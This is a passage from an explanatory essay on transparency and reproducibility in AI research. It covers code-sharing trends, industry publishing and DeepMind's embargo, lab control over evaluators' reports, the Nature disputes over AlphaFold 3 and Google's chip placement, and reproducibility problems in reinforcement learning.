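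Several studies of what companies and universities publish at conferences seem to show that openness has improved. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to check 56,800 conference papers from 2014 to 2024 for seven items: code, data, the split between training and test data, pseudocode, hardware, software versions and experimental settings. The share of experimental papers with at least five of the seven rose from 8% to 43%. The share of papers with neither open code nor open data fell from 29% to 4%.

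They also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They didn't rerun any experiments to get this number. For 2024 they took the 64% of papers with both code and data and multiplied it by 86%, the success rate for such papers in the earlier study of 22 papers. They then added the 27% with open data alone, multiplied by 33%:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

The remaining 9% used private data and contributed nothing to the total. The result depends on the accuracy of those two success rates and on the assumption that they were the same at every conference and in every year.

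They found that in the early years, papers written entirely by academics usually documented more than papers with at least one industry author. From 2018 the pattern reversed. Over the whole decade, the two groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The share of papers with an industry author fell from a peak between 2018 and 2021.

Companies could produce this pattern either by becoming more open or by withholding more papers. Suppose a company's researchers write 100 papers, 20 of which describe methods that competitors want. The company releases code for none of those 20 and for 60 of the other 80. If it publishes all 100, 60% of its papers have code. If it withholds the sensitive 20, 75% do, although outsiders learn less. Coakley and colleagues similarly suggest that the industry papers still being published may be essentially academic work whose code no longer gives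 the company an edge.

Another problem is that Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as having open code if it mentioned a link. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, checked the links in 55,377 papers from five conferences from 2021 to 2025. They tried to download the software and used a language model to check whether it included code for training or testing the model. Many links were dead, and some led to a page with only a short description. They found usable code for around half of the 2024 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, compared with 69% of that year's experimental papers in Coakley and colleagues' data. Dead links explain only part of this gap, because the two studies cover different sets of conferences and only Coakley and colleagues excluded theoretical papers.

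Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked decline in code sharing in 2025 at all five conferences. The counts in their appendix support a more limited claim. The table shows the number of papers with code as a percentage of the papers they downloaded.

| Conference | Any code, 2024 | Any code, 2025 | Training code, 2024 | Training code, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ICLR (April) | 53% | 53% | 49% | 47% |
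| CVPR (June) | 46% | 44% | 43% | 39% |
| ICML (July) | 44% | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| ICCV (October)* | 48% | 41% | 46% | 35% |
| NeurIPS (December) | 51% | 49% | 47% | 36% |

*ICCV meets every second year, so its earlier figures are for 2023. The months are those of the 2025 meetings.

The share of papers with any code fell clearly at ICCV, slipped by about two points at CVPR and NeurIPS, and stayed flat at ICLR and ICML. The share with training code fell at all five conferences. This is a more worrying sign, because outsiders can use testing code to check a finished model but not to repeat the work that produced it.

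Even this decline may be partly due to late code releases. Authors often release their code after the conference, and the researchers collected their citation data in January 2026, only weeks after NeurIPS. If they downloaded the code at about the same time, authors at the later conferences had had much less time to publish it. The largest falls in training code were at ICCV and NeurIPS, the last two meetings of the year, which fits this explanation. Repeating the count in 2027 would show how much of the decline was due to delay. The study also doesn't separate companies from universities, so it can't show whether private labs caused the fall.

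### Papers that companies fund

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and their colleagues (2025) measured industry funding instead of authorship. They searched the acknowledgments of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences for company names. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The researchers suspect the decline came from companies moving from conferences to preprints and their own websites, but also mention the pandemic and cost-cutting as possible causes.

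This fits Coakley and colleagues' finding that the industry share peaked around the same time. The agreement is useful because one study relied on authors' employers and the other on funding. But the share can fall even if companies publish as many papers as before. NeurIPS accepted 2,334 papers in 2021 and 5,290 in 2025, so a company with the same number of papers in both years would have lost more than half its share even if it withheld nothing.

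Funding acknowledgments also miss a lot of corporate research. Google employees have little reason to list Google as a funder, so their papers can be classed as unfunded. The ten conferences don't include NeurIPS, and the data stop in 2022, before GPT-4's report and well before news of DeepMind's embargo.

Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funders and 10 for papers with none. These medians are more informative than the study's headline result that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups. Those percentages are each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. The index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so dividing by that number favors the smallest group, here industry.

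The link between funding and citations is also weak for individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. That share is usually the square of the correlation, which here is less than 2%.

We can't tell from high citation counts whether companies hold back their best work. Ahmed found that companies tend to publish the papers with less commercial value, but such papers can still be very useful to other scientists. For example, researchers often cite the paper introducing PyTorch because they use the software, and Meta gave away no product by publishing it.

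Outsiders can't directly measure how much research a lab withholds, because they don't have a list of everything it has finished. The closest substitute may be to track how much individual researchers publish as they change employers. Studies of people who moved from universities to companies found that their publication output fell steeply.

### Did the embargo drive researchers away from DeepMind?

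If researchers value publishing as much as the evidence on hiring suggests, a lab that restricts publishing should find it harder to keep them. DeepMind looks like a good test. In August 2026 Nolan reported an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 of these workers joined DeepMind for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 the ratio was about two to one. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind made 49% of the hires for these jobs in 2022–23 but 18.6% in 2025–26.

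The departures include David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and left to found a startup, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold and went to Anthropic. Thirteen of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold 2 paper have now left. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the departures coincided with the lab's tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers say the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

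The timing is only loosely consistent with that idea. Zeki's comparison starts in 2023, two years before the Financial Times reported the embargo. DeepMind may have tightened its rules before the newspaper found out, but two data points can't show whether the decline began or accelerated when the rules changed. Starting in 2023 is also a problem because Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind that April. If Zeki counted those people as arrivals, the ratio of 12 to one is too high.

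The ratio also depends as much on hiring as on departures. If 5% of a lab's staff leave every year and it hires the equivalent of 60% of its staff, the ratio is 12 to one. If hiring slows to 10%, the ratio falls to two to one, even though staff are no more likely to leave. This makes comparisons with younger companies misleading. Anthropic's ratio of 22 to one in 2025 partly reflects its headcount growth of about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% at DeepMind.

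Where the leavers went doesn't fit the theory very well either. In the 12 months to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. None of these companies publishes the full training methods behind its best models, and Meta had just added its own review. Someone who left DeepMind mainly for the freedom to publish would more likely have gone to a university.

One result does fit the idea that the embargo drove researchers away. Among people who left DeepMind, 19.2% specialized in language models and systems that combine text with other media, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. An embargo on generative AI papers would affect these subjects most. DeepMind gained ground in robotics and machine learning for science, where the embargo matters less. But language model specialists are also the people OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta most want to hire, so competing offers would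 produce the same difference.

Five current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons: large cash offers, stock in companies about to go public, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Others said that the lab had turned away from open-ended science toward Gemini. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly asked to build products. This shift probably also led to the embargo, so a researcher who dislikes both may not know which mattered more.

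The publication rules probably contributed to some departures, but Zeki's data don't show that the rules caused the overall decline. A stronger test would compare DeepMind staff whose work fell under the embargo with colleagues whose work did not, before and after the rules took effect. It would also need to account for the outside offers each group received.

### What outside evaluators may publish

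As labs publish less about their methods, outsiders depend more on evaluators whom the labs allow to work inside them. These evaluators can examine unreleased models and learn things that aren't in any paper, but they usually need the lab's agreement to publish what they find.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company should not edit the main findings that outside evaluators publish. OpenAI made a similar commitment days later. On 13 October Reuters reported that both companies had nevertheless sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two people who knew about the labs' talks with evaluators, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). They said both labs had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though one added that Anthropic's talks with some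 evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

The companies worried about trade secrets, especially that embedded evaluators might take them to a rival. Ideas under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators and forbidding anyone to work at two labs at once. The second would protect secrets but make it harder for an evaluator to compare the labs.

Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said its earlier evaluators had picked their own methods and decided for themselves what to publish, but that it reserved the right to check and approve new firms' reports until those firms knew its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. Its edits usually took out confidential details, according to the company, and evaluators were free to tell readers about any large cuts.

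These arrangements differ in how much they let readers see. If a company removes a passage and the evaluator can say so, readers at least know that something is missing and can ask why. A company with the right to approve the whole report has more power, because it could delay or block an unfavorable report without readers finding out. DeepMind's internal vetting gives it the same power, although outside evaluators, unlike employees, can refuse the contract.

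## Journal review when the company keeps the code

Scientific journals also ask outsiders to judge a company's work. These referees are in one way more independent than evaluators inside a lab, because the journal's editor chooses them and the company can't edit their reports. But they see only what the authors submit, so if the authors leave out the code, the referees have to assess a program without running it.

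*Nature* has published two prominent Google papers without the materials outsiders needed to repeat the work. The 2024 paper describes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules, and the 2021 paper describes a reinforcement learning system that arranges the parts of a computer chip. Outside groups have since rebuilt AlphaFold 3 and come close to its accuracy on most tasks. Researchers still disagree about whether the chip system is better than older methods.

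### What referees receive and what they can test

An editor first decides whether a paper is worth reviewing. If it is, the editor sends it to a few specialist referees, who read the article and its supplementary information, an appendix that can be much longer than the article. They write reports, the authors revise the paper and answer the criticisms, and the referees usually see the new version. The referees only advise the editor, who makes the decision and can overrule them.

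*Nature*'s rules on code have become stricter over time. EASE's *Code share* (2015) records that in 2014 the journal began requiring a statement on whether the code behind a paper's conclusions was available and with what restrictions. Authors could comply by stating that it wasn't available. In early 2018 the Nature journals added that editors would decide case by case whether to ask reviewers to check code that was central to a paper, according to Scientifically Sound's *Preparing computer code for peer-review* (2019).

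The publisher Springer Nature now has its rules in *Our Code Policy*. Referees at any of its journals may request the code if they need it to evaluate a paper, and the Nature journals require authors to submit code for review. The rules on public release are less clear. The publisher "strongly" encourages authors to release new code, which sounds optional, but it also says that submitting a paper implies that all relevant new code will be freely available to any researcher. It accepts that some code can't be public, such as code that would expose private data about research participants, and requires authors to state the conditions for access in such cases. The policy doesn't mention trade secrets, but private data is only an example, so editors can make other exceptions.

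Referees don't always look at the code they receive. *Supporting Open Code* (Pastrana, June 2026), by a Springer Nature vice president, describes a service that packages a paper's code and data so that referees can run them privately, with free computing time. Between 25% and 41% of authors accepted the service when offered it, and about 25% of reviewers reported checking the code. If each of three referees had an independent 25% chance of checking, at least one would do so for 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, of papers. The true share is probably lower, since referees are likely to check the same papers, such as those whose code is easy to run.

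Editors can get much more code shared if they insist on it. *Nature Computational Science* has enforced code sharing during review since its launch in 2021, and Pastrana reports that all 205 of its research articles made their code public. But authors who didn't want to share could have submitted elsewhere, so a general journal with the same rule might lose some papers.

A referee without the code can still check whether the authors compared their method with strong alternatives, whether test examples might have leaked into the training data, and whether the conclusions follow from the numbers. The referee can also ask for more experiments, but the authors run them and report the results. A referee is much less likely to catch a programming error, a step missing from the written description, or a set of examples chosen because they looked good.

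If the model can be downloaded, as DeepSeek's R1 could, referees can try new inputs and look for failures. But almost no referee can retrain a large model, because referees are unpaid and have only a few weeks to write a report. Even with complete code, then, they can test the finished model but have to trust the authors' account of how it was produced.

### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in that shape. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released with its code in 2021, predicts these shapes. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including drugs. It starts with the atoms in random positions and corrects them step by step, a technique called diffusion. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs.

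*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) appeared on 8 May 2024. One of its main tests used PoseBusters, a public set of 428 proteins with small molecules attached. A prediction counted as correct if the small molecule's atoms were typically within 2 ångströms of their true positions, roughly the width of an atom. To keep the test structures out of the training data, the team trained a separate version of the model on structures released by September 2019. This version was far more accurate than conventional programs, even though those programs received information from the solved protein structures.

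The paper also disclosed the model's failures. On the same benchmark, 4.4% of the predictions had a molecule with the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. The model sometimes predicted orderly structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. For antibodies, its best prediction kept improving even after hundreds of attempts, so high accuracy required a lot of extra computing.

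The paper left out the code and weights, but the training data came from public databases, and the supplement contained pseudocode and many of the training settings. Abramson and colleagues also published AlphaFold 3's predictions for PoseBusters, so anyone could recompute the score. That would expose a scoring mistake, but it couldn't show how well the program would do on molecules that a referee picked.

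DeepMind gave everyone else a free website. It initially allowed ten predictions a day, for non-commercial use only. At that rate, one user would have needed almost two and a half years to predict the 8,856 structures in the paper's general test set. DeepMind soon raised the limit to 20, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins* reports a later limit of 30.

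A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) called the complaints ridiculous, since a dozen students with 20 predictions a day each could run 7,000 structures a month. That answers the complaint about volume, but users of the site also had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so they couldn't enter a new drug candidate. One of the paper's central claims was that its model could predict how such molecules bind.

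One of the referees, Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist at Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, asked for the code several times during the review and didn't get it. He told the editors that publishing without it "would be a mistake". According to GEN, *Nature* then published the revised paper without letting him review it, although he contacted the journal more than once.

Dunbrack and nine other scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, wrote an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, which had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May. They accused *Nature* of failing to enforce its own rules on giving code to reviewers. They predicted that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months and that restricted access might make it impossible to confirm that the copy worked as well as the original. They accepted that companies may profit from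 their inventions, but objected that DeepMind had gained the authority of a journal article while disclosing only as much as would suit a post on its website.

#### *Nature*'s defense

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code. She said the editors consider many factors, including biosecurity and ethics, and work with authors on substitutes such as pseudocode when the code isn't open.

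DeepMind gave a commercial reason for this decision. It initially said that the website balanced access for researchers against its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news story excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs. Biosecurity doesn't explain the decision well. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly said that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small added risk. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an ASBMB opinion article, notes that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as the reason.

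*Nature* made a better argument in an editorial, explaining that it wants to encourage private companies to publish because they fund most of the world's research and often don't submit it for peer review. If DeepMind would otherwise have published nothing, scientists were better off with a detailed paper and no code. But soon after the protest began, DeepMind promised to release the code and weights, which suggests it might have promised this earlier if *Nature* had required it.

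Letting companies withhold their code may also be unfair to university scientists. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist at Columbia University, pointed out that *Nature* expects university scientists to provide their source code. Companies that withhold theirs get the same recognition for less disclosure, and other labs may start asking for the same treatment.

#### Release after six months

DeepMind put AlphaFold 3's code online on 11 November 2024, as The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reported. In *Addendum*, a note that *Nature* attached to the paper two weeks later, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) say that the company has released the "inference code", which runs a finished model. A year later the training code was still unavailable, according to Drug Discovery Online (2025).

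The weights come with tighter conditions. Applicants fill out Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form, and Google decides at its "sole discretion" whether to approve them. Applicants must belong to a university, nonprofit, government body or similar organization, and they can't use the model for commercial work or use its predictions to train a similar model. Each copy of the weights contains a unique identifier, which would help Google trace a leak.

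DeepMind originally licensed the code only for non-commercial use but later relaxed the terms. By June 2026, the *AlphaFold 3* README listed the license as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. The change had a limited effect because the restrictions on the weights stayed. A drug company could legally adapt the code but still couldn't run it with the weights that made it accurate.

### Rebuilding AlphaFold 3

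By then several groups had made their own versions, both because AlQuraishi and others wanted to study how the model learned and because drug companies couldn't use the original. The table lists four of the best-known versions.

| Model | Developer | First public release | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a US startup | September 2024 | Non-commercial at first, later Apache 2.0 |
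| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | November 2024 | MIT |
| Protenix | ByteDance, TikTok's parent company | By January 2025; version 1 in February 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| OpenFold3 | OpenFold Consortium, a nonprofit | October 2025 (preview) | Apache 2.0 |

All four licenses now allow commercial use. The models differ more in what else their developers released. Chai Discovery provided weights and code for running Chai-1, but not for training it. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues released Boltz-1's training code and data as well (*Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, 2025).

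The OpenFold Consortium trained its October 2025 preview of OpenFold3 on more than 300,000 experimental structures and 13 million computer-generated ones. In March 2026 it released the training data and the code for training and testing, so outsiders could retrain the model or repeat its benchmarks. Novo Nordisk and Bayer had already committed to using OpenFold3.

The open letter was right that a rebuild would take months. Chai-1 appeared four months after the *Nature* paper and Boltz-1 about six. The Boltz-1 preprint came out about a week after DeepMind released its code, so its developers must have done most of the work from the published description. The paper was good enough for capable teams to build on, which also counts in *Nature*'s favor.

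#### How accurate are the rebuilds?

In MIT Jameel Clinic's *Boltz-1*, Wohlwend and colleagues reported that their model reached AlphaFold 3's level of accuracy. Part of their evidence was indirect, because they reasoned that the model matched Chai-1 "and, therefore, AlphaFold3". That inference holds only if Chai-1 equaled AlphaFold 3 on the same kinds of problems. On one public test of how well models reproduce the contacts between proteins and small molecules, Boltz-1 scored 65% and Chai-1 scored 40%. Two models that differ this much can hardly both equal AlphaFold 3, so claims of parity must depend heavily on the test.

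Later claims also suggest that the early ones were too generous. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* describes RF3, another open version, as narrowing the gap between AlphaFold 3 and existing open models, which implies that a gap remained. When Protenix reached version 1 on 5 February 2026, according to its release history, the software company Apheris relayed the claim that it was the first fully open model to match AlphaFold 3 under comparable conditions. Apheris offers Protenix through its own product, so it isn't a neutral judge. If the claim is right, outsiders took 21 months rather than six to catch up.

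The largest remaining gap is in predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, which matters for many modern drugs. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, a 2026 review, cites a benchmark on which AlphaFold 3 succeeded in 47.9% of antibody predictions, well ahead of the other models. The OpenFold Consortium calls its model competitive on most tasks but lists antibodies as a priority for improvement. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* describes Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, as still slightly less accurate overall than AlphaFold 3.

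In other respects, the copies have gone beyond the original. Boltz-2 also estimates how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein, which helps chemists judge whether a drug candidate is likely to be strong enough. *Boltz-2* describes the model as building on both AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1.

#### What *Nature*'s acceptance meant

*Nature*'s acceptance meant that the editors, after expert review, considered the method credible and the tests convincing. It didn't mean that all the referees were satisfied or that any had run the program. Teams without access to DeepMind's code later rebuilt the program from the same ideas and got similar results, which is strong evidence that the method works.

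But some weaknesses only show up when people can experiment with a model. The 2026 review describes a test in which researchers altered the part of a protein where a small molecule normally binds. The changes should have disrupted the binding, but AlphaFold 3 still tended to put the molecule in its usual place. The model may have partly memorized familiar structures instead of learning the underlying physics. Dunbrack could not have run this test as a referee because he had only a written description, not working software.

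### Google's method for arranging chips

The chip paper led to a longer and angrier dispute. A modern chip contains large ready-made blocks called macros, such as memory units, and up to millions of tiny circuits called standard cells. Designers need to arrange the macros so that the wires between these parts are short and don't crowd into the same areas. Long wires slow the chip down and waste power.

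Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues at Google treated this as a game for an RL agent. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains the main steps. The agent places macros one at a time on a grid representing the chip. Once it has placed them all, a conventional program fills in the standard cells, pulling connected ones together as if springs joined them. The environment then computes a reward from estimates of wire length and congestion.

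In tests of Google's public software, the layouts' costs fit this formula:

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and all three quantities are scaled to be comparable. A layout with a wire length of 0.066, density of 0.755 and congestion of 1.053 has a cost of 0.97. A lower cost gives a higher reward.

The agent learns slowly because it gets this score only at the end. If it places 100 macros and the layout is poor, the score doesn't show which placements caused the problem. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits the Google team with being the first to treat macro placement as an RL problem, but criticizes the method for needing so many attempts.

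Google pre-trained the agent on other chips before it worked on a new one, so that it didn't have to start from nothing. For this training, the team used up to 20 blocks from Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. In *Nature*, the team reported that its method took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

The TPU designs are trade secrets. Even with all the code, nobody outside Google could have repeated the comparison with the company's human designers.

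### Five years of argument

Andrew Kahng, a chip design expert at the University of California, San Diego, wrote a favorable commentary that *Nature* published with the paper, but he later became one of the method's most important critics. His group's study, now titled *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), tested Google's software on chip designs that anyone can download. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) is the main reply to the critics.

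| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | *Nature* publishes the paper and Kahng's commentary. |
| January 2022 | Google releases code, but not the TPU designs or a pre-trained model. |
| February 2023 | Kahng's group posts its first assessment and finds that other methods often do better. |
| June 2023 | Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, posts a highly critical review of the evidence. |
| September 2023 | *Nature* warns readers that the performance claims are in question and says it is investigating. Kahng retracts his commentary. |
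| September 2024 | *Nature* publishes an addendum to the paper. Google names the method AlphaChip and releases a pre-trained model. |
| November 2024 | *Communications of the ACM* publishes Markov's critique. Goldie and colleagues post their reply. |
| After September 2024 | Kahng's group updates its assessment with tests of Google's pre-trained model. |

Kahng explained in his retraction note that new information about the methods had changed his view of what the paper contributed. Some of this information came from the code. Google had supplied parts of the code only as compiled programs, which outsiders can run but not read, so Kahng's group had to work out what those programs did. The group found steps that the paper hadn't clearly described. Though incomplete, the 2022 code release was therefore more useful to critics than the paper alone.

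Markov argued that the paper left out important steps and most of the data needed to check it, and that both human designers and older software did better than its method. Goldie and colleagues object that one of the three papers he analyzed was his own unpublished work and that he didn't disclose this. He also works for Synopsys, which sells chip design software. These are good reasons to read his critique carefully, but Google's researchers also have an interest in the outcome. We can't judge how well the method works from either side's interests.

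### Pre-training, computing power and secret designs

Goldie and colleagues make four main objections to the 2023 assessment. They say Kahng's group didn't pre-train the agent, stopped training it too early, and tested it on designs that weren't typical of modern chips. They also say the group used half as many GPUs (the chips that did the training) and a twentieth as many "collectors" (the copies of the program that practice placing macros).

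The objection about pre-training is reasonable, because learning from earlier chips was central to the method. But Kahng's group had a reasonable excuse for not pre-training, since Google hadn't released a pre-trained model at the time. Google had also written in the notes accompanying its code that training from scratch on a processor called Ariane produced results comparable to or better than those in the paper.

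Google's 2024 release allowed a fairer test. The table shows results from the updated assessment for Ariane and for a larger processor called BlackParrot. Wire length is in meters. Delay is the total time by which signals arrive late across the chip, in billionths of a second. Lower is better for both. Simulated annealing is an older method that makes random changes to a layout. It keeps most of the improvements and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck.

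| Method | Ariane: wire | Ariane: delay | BlackParrot: wire | BlackParrot: delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RL from scratch | 4.6 | 119 | 47.8 | 1,203 |
| RL with Google's pre-training | 5.0 | 52 | 33.2 | 1,487 |
| Simulated annealing | **4.0** | 117 | 28.9 | 3,013 |
| Commercial software | 4.1 | 197 | **23.1** | **356** |
| Human designer | 4.7 | **47** | | |

Pre-training clearly affected the results. It cut the delay on Ariane by more than half and the wire length on BlackParrot by 31%, but it made the wires on Ariane 7% longer and the delay on BlackParrot 24% worse. On Ariane, the pre-trained agent had less delay than the commercial software but didn't beat the human designer on either measure. On BlackParrot, the commercial software was much better than the agent on both measures and took about 20 minutes, compared with 64 hours for RL.

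These results support neither the claim that Google's method generally beats human experts nor the claim that it is useless. They cover only two designs, and an RL agent can produce different layouts each time it trains, so small differences may be due to chance.

#### Would more computing power help?

The updated tests used eight GPUs and 576 CPUs, and Google could still argue that its method needs more. More training should help the agent minimize its cost function, but a lower value doesn't always mean a better chip. On BlackParrot, pre-trained RL scored 0.97, slightly better than the commercial software's 1.02, but its layout needed 43% more wire and had more than four times the delay. Simulated annealing had the lowest value, 0.88, and the worst delay.

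Part of the problem may therefore be the reward. The 2026 paper on expert-level placement notes that a good layout also depends on factors such as power delivery and electrical characteristics. It proposes learning the reward from layouts made by human experts, so the agent aims for what experts want. If the reward is the main weakness, running Google's original method on more computers would only partly close the gap.

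#### The designs only Google can see

The disagreement about test designs is the hardest to resolve. Kahng's group used public designs so that others could repeat the work. The results above are for a 45-nanometer manufacturing process, which is many generations old, and Google's method might do better on the newer chips it was developed for. Google says it has used the method in chips across its parent company, Alphabet, and that outside chipmakers have extended it.

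Google's continued use of the tool is evidence in its favor, since engineers are unlikely to keep using a tool that makes their chips worse. But it doesn't show that the tool is better than the best alternative, which Google's engineers may not have tested as thoroughly. Google could settle much of the dispute by releasing an old TPU block that no longer has commercial value, or by letting an independent group run all the methods on current designs under a confidentiality agreement.

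Researchers have kept developing learning-based methods without waiting for an answer. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists seven later ones, several of which try to fix specific weaknesses in Google's approach. One learns from existing layouts, and another improves a finished layout instead of building one from scratch. The paper's own method uses evolutionary search. The original idea was clearly influential, whether or not Google's version was the best way to arrange a chip.

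*Nature*'s referees could judge from the manuscript that the idea was new and promising, and later research supports that judgment. The claim that the method matched or beat human experts depended on private designs. *Nature*'s investigation and addendum show that the journal still stands behind the paper, but they didn't give outsiders a way to check the comparison with human experts.

Public data were the biggest difference between the two cases. DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3's code, but other groups could train their own versions on public protein structures and compare them on public tests. Google released much of the chip code within a year, but the argument continued because the designs behind the main result stayed secret. When a journal has to compromise with a company, a public test that outsiders can repeat may be more useful than the code.

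## Reproducing game-playing systems published without code

Board games provide a public test that the chip-placement dispute lacked. The rules of Go are public, and a long match shows which of two programs is stronger. In 2017 and 2018 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in *Nature* and *Science* but kept the training code and the trained networks private. Outsiders began rebuilding them within days. Facebook built one version, and another outsider later trained a program that beat it, using about a fiftieth of the computing power Facebook had used for training.

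That outcome is surprising because RL results are unusually hard to reproduce. In the same years, researchers struggled to repeat one another's results on much simpler tasks, even when they had the code.

### Random seeds and coding details

An RL program makes many random choices, such as its starting weights and the actions it tries. A number called the seed fixes the sequence of random choices, so two runs with different seeds differ from the start. The differences can then grow, because the system generates its own training data. For example, a robot that finds a good way of walking early on will collect more data about walking, while in another run it may spend the same time learning only to delay its falls.

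Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed how much results can vary with the random seed alone. They used an algorithm called TRPO to teach a simulated robot, HalfCheetah, to run, repeating the training ten times with identical settings and different seeds. When they averaged the results in two groups of five, the groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so this one split doesn't show how often such a difference occurs. Still, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep RL papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

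Results also varied between implementations of the same algorithm. Henderson and colleagues ran three public versions of TRPO with the same main settings, and their average scores on HalfCheetah were 1,939, 834 and 205. Changing the settings could have an even larger effect. With PPO, a popular algorithm, a one-legged robot scored 2,790 with a small policy network and 61 with a larger one. If a paper left out the size of the network, someone trying to reproduce the higher score could have failed for that reason alone.

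Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, asked how much of PPO's success came from the idea in its paper. Both PPO and TRPO try to keep each update small, so that one batch of misleading experience can't ruin the policy. TRPO limits the average change in the policy directly, which takes a lot of computation. PPO uses a shortcut. For each action, let ρ be the new policy's probability of choosing it divided by the old policy's, and let A be how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO maximizes the average of

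min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a good action has A = 1. Making the action 50% more likely counts for only 1.2, the same as making it 20% more likely, so the algorithm has no reason to go further.

OpenAI's public PPO code also contained at least nine additions that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. For example, the code rescaled the rewards, standardized what the robot observed, and gradually reduced the training step size. Engstrom and colleagues removed additions like these from PPO and gave similar ones to TRPO. The table shows average scores on three simulated robots.

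| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TRPO without the additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | **1,030** |
| PPO without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the additions | **3,292** | **2,513** | 806 |

On Hopper, switching from plain TRPO to plain PPO added 99 points, while the additions were worth 371 points to PPO and 423 to TRPO. The Humanoid result probably slightly overstates how well TRPO does against PPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO but used OpenAI's combination for PPO. That doesn't affect the comparison of PPO with and without the additions. Someone who rebuilt PPO from its core idea alone would have scored 15 to 17% lower on these tasks and might well have blamed a bug. Engstrom and colleagues could trace the difference to the missing additions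 because OpenAI had published the code.

Later researchers looked further into both implementation details and random seeds. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) cites a guide that lists 37 implementation details for PPO alone. It also cites newer studies that compare RL methods for language models inside a single program, so that coding differences don't affect the comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Agarwal and colleagues of a set of Atari games on which researchers often ran each method five times. If researchers prefer whichever method has the higher average, a useless change will look like an improvement about half the time. Several widely cited improvements vanished or reversed once Agarwal and colleagues accounted for the uncertainty from so few runs. They recommended reporting a range instead of a single score,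 and dropping the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging.

Researchers now treat such precautions as routine. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises running several seeds, saving enough information to rerun each one, and not expecting two runs to match exactly, even on the same machine. Outsiders may therefore not get the published score even with the code, but without it they can't tell whether a lower score comes from bad luck, a missing detail or an exaggerated claim.

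### How AlphaGo Zero teaches itself

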